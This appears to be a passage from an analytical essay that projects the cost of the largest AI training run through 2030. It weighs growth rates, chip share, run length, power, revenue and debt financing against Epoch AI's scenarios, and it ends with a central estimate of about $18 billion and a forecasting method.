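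| Growth per year | Increase over four years | Cost at the end of 2030 | With the range for the starting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 150-fold | $150 billion | $75 billion to $300 billion |
| 2.5 times | 39-fold | $39 billion | $20 billion to $78 billion |
| 1.7 times | 8.4-fold | $8.4 billion | $4 billion to $17 billion |

The highest rate is the trend since 2020, and the middle one is close to what Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023. The lowest is roughly the growth rate of world spending on AI chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second gives spending growth of about 1.7 times a year.

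The two periods do not match, and price-performance has improved in jumps, so the division is weak evidence by itself. But the capital spending of the big cloud companies has grown at about the same pace. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Growth was even faster in the latest quarter, when spending was over $210 billion, up 84 percent from a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

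### How long one run can outgrow the total

If the cost of the largest run grows faster than total spending on chips, the run takes a larger share of that spending each year. If the cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and total spending by a factor of 1.7, the run's share roughly doubles annually.

A $1 billion training run in the middle of 2026 would have occupied a little under 1 percent of the world's AI chips. At $2 an hour, $1 billion rents 500 million H100-hours, or about 230,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take three months to install, and that the stock was roughly tripling each year. If later runs also last 90 days, the largest run of 2030 would occupy about 18 percent of the world's AI chips at the highest growth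 rate, 5 percent at the middle rate, and 1 percent at the lowest.

How large the share could become depends on how much of the world's compute one developer controls and how much of that it will give to one run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 percent. In its illustration, the two companies begin with 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world as a whole, which doubles their joint share in two and a half years. Each would then have about a fifth of the total. If one of them gave half of its chips to a single run, the run would take 10 percent of the world's chips. The time until it reaches that limit is

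years = log10(largest share / present share) / log10(run's growth / total growth)

The largest run's share of the total rises from 1 percent to 10 percent in 3.2 years if its cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and in six years if the factor is 2.5. Once the share reaches the 10 percent limit, the run's cost can grow only as fast as the total. The highest projection would reach that limit early in 2030 and end the year at about $84 billion instead of $150 billion.

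Giving half of its chips to one run would be a drastic step for any developer. GPT-4.5 used about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI's compute bill could have paid for. Chips have since become more valuable for other work, and those used for training can't serve paying customers at the same time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about 10 times a year, while the number the world's chips could serve was growing 3 to 4 times.

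Scarcity can also raise the cost of a run without making it larger. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that rental prices per chip-hour had risen by about 30 percent that year. A forecaster converting dollars into compute should check whether spending grew because runs used more compute or because prices rose.

### Why runs should not last much longer than nine months

The limit of 10 percent assumes that runs keep lasting about 90 days. A developer can also spend more by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

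There is an economic reason to expect this to stop. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more computing time, but it has to begin with older chips and worse algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length t is worth

t × e^(−g × t)

which is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware price-performance 1.35 times. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, which is 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

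The argument assumes that a developer can't change its chips or methods during a run. That isn't entirely true, and Epoch AI itself thinks developers can add new chips partway through. Faster research would shorten the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the formula would put it at less than six months.

If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed to the historical growth in cost, so if runs stop getting longer and developers otherwise continue as before, cost would grow much more slowly. The highest projection would fall to the middle one, because 3.5 divided by 1.4 is 2.5.

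The largest runs seem to have more room to lengthen than the trend implies. Those for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 probably lasted between 100 and 122 days, and extending them to 8.6 months would multiply their cost by 2.1 to 2.6. Spread over four years, this would multiply cost by only 1.2 to 1.3 a year. Competition may prevent even this increase. Epoch AI kept runs at 100 days in the low case of its 2025 model because developers are under pressure to release better models frequently.

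### Data centres and power

Longer runs also need smaller clusters for the same money. At late-2026 prices, a cluster costs almost 12 times as much as a 90-day run on it, but only 4 times as much as an 8.6-month run. The ratio should stay about the same as chips improve, provided that rental prices fall in line with purchase prices. At $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, the three projections imply:

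| Cost of the run | Cluster for 90 days | Power | Cluster for 8.6 months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $1.7 trillion | 46 GW | $600 billion | 16 GW |
| $39 billion | $450 billion | 12 GW | $155 billion | 4 GW |
| $8.4 billion | $97 billion | 2.5 GW | $33 billion | 0.9 GW |

Epoch AI modelled the price per gigawatt for a typical American site, assuming that a large cloud company owns it, fills it with one type of Nvidia server and takes all its electricity from the grid. Generating power on site would probably cost more. Using Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware, would lower the power figures by about a seventh.

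Data centre construction is the best evidence for forecasting the next two years. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. It dates the start of construction from satellite images and permits, so outsiders can already see most of the sites that could host a very large run at the beginning of 2028. The largest on Epoch AI's list for that date is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, about two and a half times Colossus 2's current total.

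Using all of Hyperion for 90 days would cost about $11 billion if the price of an H100-hour falls from $2 to $1.34 by then. In the highest projection, the largest run costs $3.5 billion at that date. A shortage of buildings is therefore unlikely to limit the largest run before 2028, although a developer may not get a whole site to itself. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the site's owner as users of Colossus 2.

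Electricity is more likely to be the limit in 2030. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, forecasts how much power the largest training runs will need, which Epoch AI summarised as 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. If runs last 8.6 months, the middle spending projection would require about 4 gigawatts and the highest about 16. A 90-day run costing $150 billion would need 46 gigawatts, almost half of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have by then.

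Power plants take longer to build than the data centres they supply. In its analysis of a hypothetical national AI project, Epoch AI cites a historical building time of around five years for plants above 3 gigawatts. A plant of that size will probably not be ready by the end of 2030 unless it is already under way. The same analysis suggests that the project could instead use plants that are already planned. The gas-fired plants due to open in 2027 alone have a combined capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, enough for a 7.4-gigawatt cluster. But one project would then have to claim most of that year's new gas-fired capacity.

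Extending the trend in single sites gives a much more optimistic estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would grow from about one gigawatt at the end of 2026 to 28 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The trend is weak evidence about a site of that size because it covers barely two years and began when the largest sites were small. Developers who need more than a few gigawatts will more likely connect several sites.

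### Developer revenue

Somebody also has to pay for the run. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 billion run costs about 2.5 percent of its annual revenue at that pace. If the ratio stays the same, the developer of a $150 billion run needs revenue of $6 trillion a year, which nobody will have in 2030. A developer willing to spend 10 percent of its revenue on one run would need:

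| Cost of the run | Revenue needed | Growth per year from $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $1.5 trillion | 2.5 times |
| $39 billion | $390 billion | 1.8 times |
| $8.4 billion | $84 billion | 1.2 times |

Growth of 2.5 times a year is slower than either leading developer's recent revenue growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. It also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely grow by over 100 percent a year. The highest projection requires a developer to grow faster than that for four more years, starting from $40 billion.

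Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes a more favourable view. It argues that continuing current trends would require investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the largest models, and that this could be justified. However, most of that investment would go into a cluster that the developer can reuse, while the table above includes only the cost of the run.

### Borrowing the money

Debt can finance clusters that developers could not buy out of current revenue. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans, about five and a half times the company's revenue.

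Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Investors lend to a company set up only for this deal, which buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans, and the lenders can claim the machines if the payments stop. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into service, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the loans. The largest block of that $30 billion, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not cover pays 8.5 percent.

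A similar arrangement covers the buildings. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, and the evidence supports this for the next year or two. At the same ratio of debt to revenue, Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would support about $375 billion of borrowing. That is more than twice the price of the cluster needed for an 8.6-month training run costing $39 billion.

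The ratio may not hold at a larger scale, because the suppliers' promises have to grow along with the loans. Broadcom and the lenders present the TPU deal as the first on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, 20 gigawatts would cost nearly $700 billion, and Broadcom would be responsible for about $600 billion if it backed the same proportion. Lenders may stop needing such promises once the early loans have performed well, but they could equally decide that one supplier is carrying too much of the risk.

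### Whether total spending can keep growing

The big cloud companies own much of the hardware that developers rent, and their capital spending is catching up with their cash from operations. Using figures from 2023 to early 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of these companies was growing 70 percent a year, while cash from operations was growing 23 percent. At those rates, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, though the exact date depended on which quarters the fit included.

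Capital spending overtook operating cash flow roughly when expected. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the five largest technology companies as spending more than their operations could cover. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese business report, gives third-quarter free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, as −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet and Meta should not have gone negative until 2027. Part of Alphabet's outflow came from a European Union fine and a build-up of TPU inventory, so its figure looks worse than the trend in AI spending would justify.

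A company with negative cash flow can keep investing. These companies are still profitable, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, share sales and large leases. But they now depend on outside investors, who can change their minds. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent in a day after its results. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked a $1 trillion fall in share values partly to fears about the spending. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects the cash flow of the six largest builders to recover only by 2029.

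There is little sign of a slowdown in 2027. 王 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, nearly 1.8 times the 2026 level. Such expectations can be too high or too low. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

Four more years of growth at 1.7 times a year are much harder to believe. Epoch AI puts the world's AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to 3 percent of US GDP. Growth at that rate would multiply it by 8.4, to more than $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's US GDP. The same rate gives the lowest of the three projections for the largest run, but applying it to total spending means assuming that AI will have transformed the economy by 2030.

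If total spending instead grows by a factor of 1.7 in 2027 and 1.2 a year after that, it reaches about $2.9 trillion in 2030. A 90-day run on a tenth of the world's chips would then cost around $29 billion, and an 8.6-month run $85 billion. Both figures are somewhat too low, because the stock of chips keeps growing for a few years after spending slows. In this case the highest projection is impossible, and the middle one is possible only if the largest run uses a much larger share of the world's chips than it does now or lasts much longer.

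### Epoch AI's three scenarios

In May 2025, Epoch AI published three scenarios for the cluster used for the largest training run of 2030. Each scenario gives the cluster's acquisition cost, which includes the chips, servers and network but not the buildings.

The median scenario starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and reaches $200 billion by the start of 2030. It continues the historical trend because developers' revenue had been growing at a similar pace. After 2030, when power and chips become scarce, growth slows to 20 percent a year. Epoch AI describes the historical trend as spending growing about 3 times a year, but after five years at that rate, spending would exceed $700 billion. Reaching $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3 times a year.

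In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers finish the clusters already under construction, and spending then levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, spending reaches $1 trillion because investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy and bring in trillions in revenue, and developers avoid the usual permit delays.

One of Epoch AI's two checks on these paths was a staff survey. On 24 March 2025, it asked 13 of its staff for a median and an 80 percent range for the investment in the largest run of 2028, and it chose paths that passed close to the average answers. The scenarios therefore fit the opinion of people who knew the data, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the same organisation produced both the scenarios and the survey answers.

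For the other check, Epoch AI added up the compute of every model it expected in 2030, which in the median scenario was about five times that of the largest run, and worked out how much power the chips would draw. The totals were unreasonably high, so it cut the median figure from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive figure from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Even after the cuts, training alone would take around 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI called the second figure plausible but unlikely. It seems even less likely than that, since it is seven times the 100 gigawatts Epoch AI expected for all AI data centres.

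A forecaster has to convert these figures before comparing them with the cost of a run. Epoch AI assumes that hardware loses 36 percent of its value each year, so a run on a new cluster uses up

1 − 0.64^(length of the run in years)

of the purchase price. Electricity adds a twentieth or so to the result. Epoch AI's median path for run length, 100 days growing 13 percent a year, reaches about six months by 2030.

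| Scenario | Cluster | 90-day run | Six-month run | 8.6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Median | $200 billion | $22 billion | $42 billion | $58 billion |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | $109 billion | $211 billion | $288 billion |

With six-month runs, the median scenario is within 10% of the $39 billion projection. Without the conversion, a reader could easily take Epoch AI's $200 billion figure as support for a $150 billion run, when it implies one costing about a quarter as much.

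The comparison also holds when spending is converted to compute. If price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, $39 billion will buy about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 at 35 percent utilisation. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* associates runs of about 10^29 FLOP with clusters costing over $100 billion. The projected $150 billion would buy 4.6 × 10^29 FLOP, more than twice the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 in its 2024 study of the limits to scaling.

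A site larger than the conservative scenario's 2030 cluster already exists. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, Colossus 2 would cost about $75 billion, of which around $50 billion is hardware. But the scenario concerns the cluster that one run uses. A $1 billion run occupies around $8 billion of hardware for 90 days, so a plateau at $30 billion is still possible.

### A central estimate and a range

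The tests leave the middle projection possible but demanding, and the highest one possible only if almost everything goes right for its developer. The largest run has plenty of room to grow during 2027 and 2028, since the sites are under construction and it takes up a small part of developers' budgets. After that, cash, power and the limit on run length all become tighter. Growth of 2.5 times a year for two years and 1.7 times for the next two gives

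log10(cost) = 9.0 + 2 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.23 = 10.26

or about $18 billion at the end of 2030. The average growth rate is 2.1 times a year, close to what the record has managed since GPT-4. A 90-day run at that price would need a cluster worth about $210 billion including buildings, or roughly $140 billion without them. Epoch AI's median scenario, which leaves the buildings out, is higher at $200 billion.

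The range has to include both sources of uncertainty. The starting cost could be off by 0.3 OOM. Average growth could plausibly be as low as 1.4 times a year, if developers go on favouring experiments over large runs, or as high as 3 times. Around the middle, that is 0.165 OOM a year in either direction, or 0.66 OOM over four years. If the two errors are independent and each range covers about 80 percent of the possibilities, the combined error is

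√(0.3² + 0.66²) = 0.72 OOM

which is a factor of about 5.3. The 80 percent range therefore runs from about $3 billion to just under $100 billion. Knowing the starting cost exactly would hardly narrow it, as growth contributes more than four-fifths of the variance.

The same steps work for other years and other definitions of cost:

1. **Fix the definition.** Decide between amortised, cloud-price, acquisition and development cost, and convert every other figure to match.
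2. **Date the starting cost.** Use the most recent run with a usable estimate, and if it is old, bring it up to date before projecting.
3. **Choose growth by horizon.** Rely on construction sites and recent growth for the first two years, then on a slower rate tied to total spending, and on budgets or a share of GDP beyond about ten years.
4. **Cap it.** Calculate the share of the world's chips, the power, the cluster price and the revenue that the result implies, and lower the growth rate if any of them is out of reach.
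5. **State a range.** Combine the errors in the starting cost and in growth, and give the probability that the range is meant to cover.
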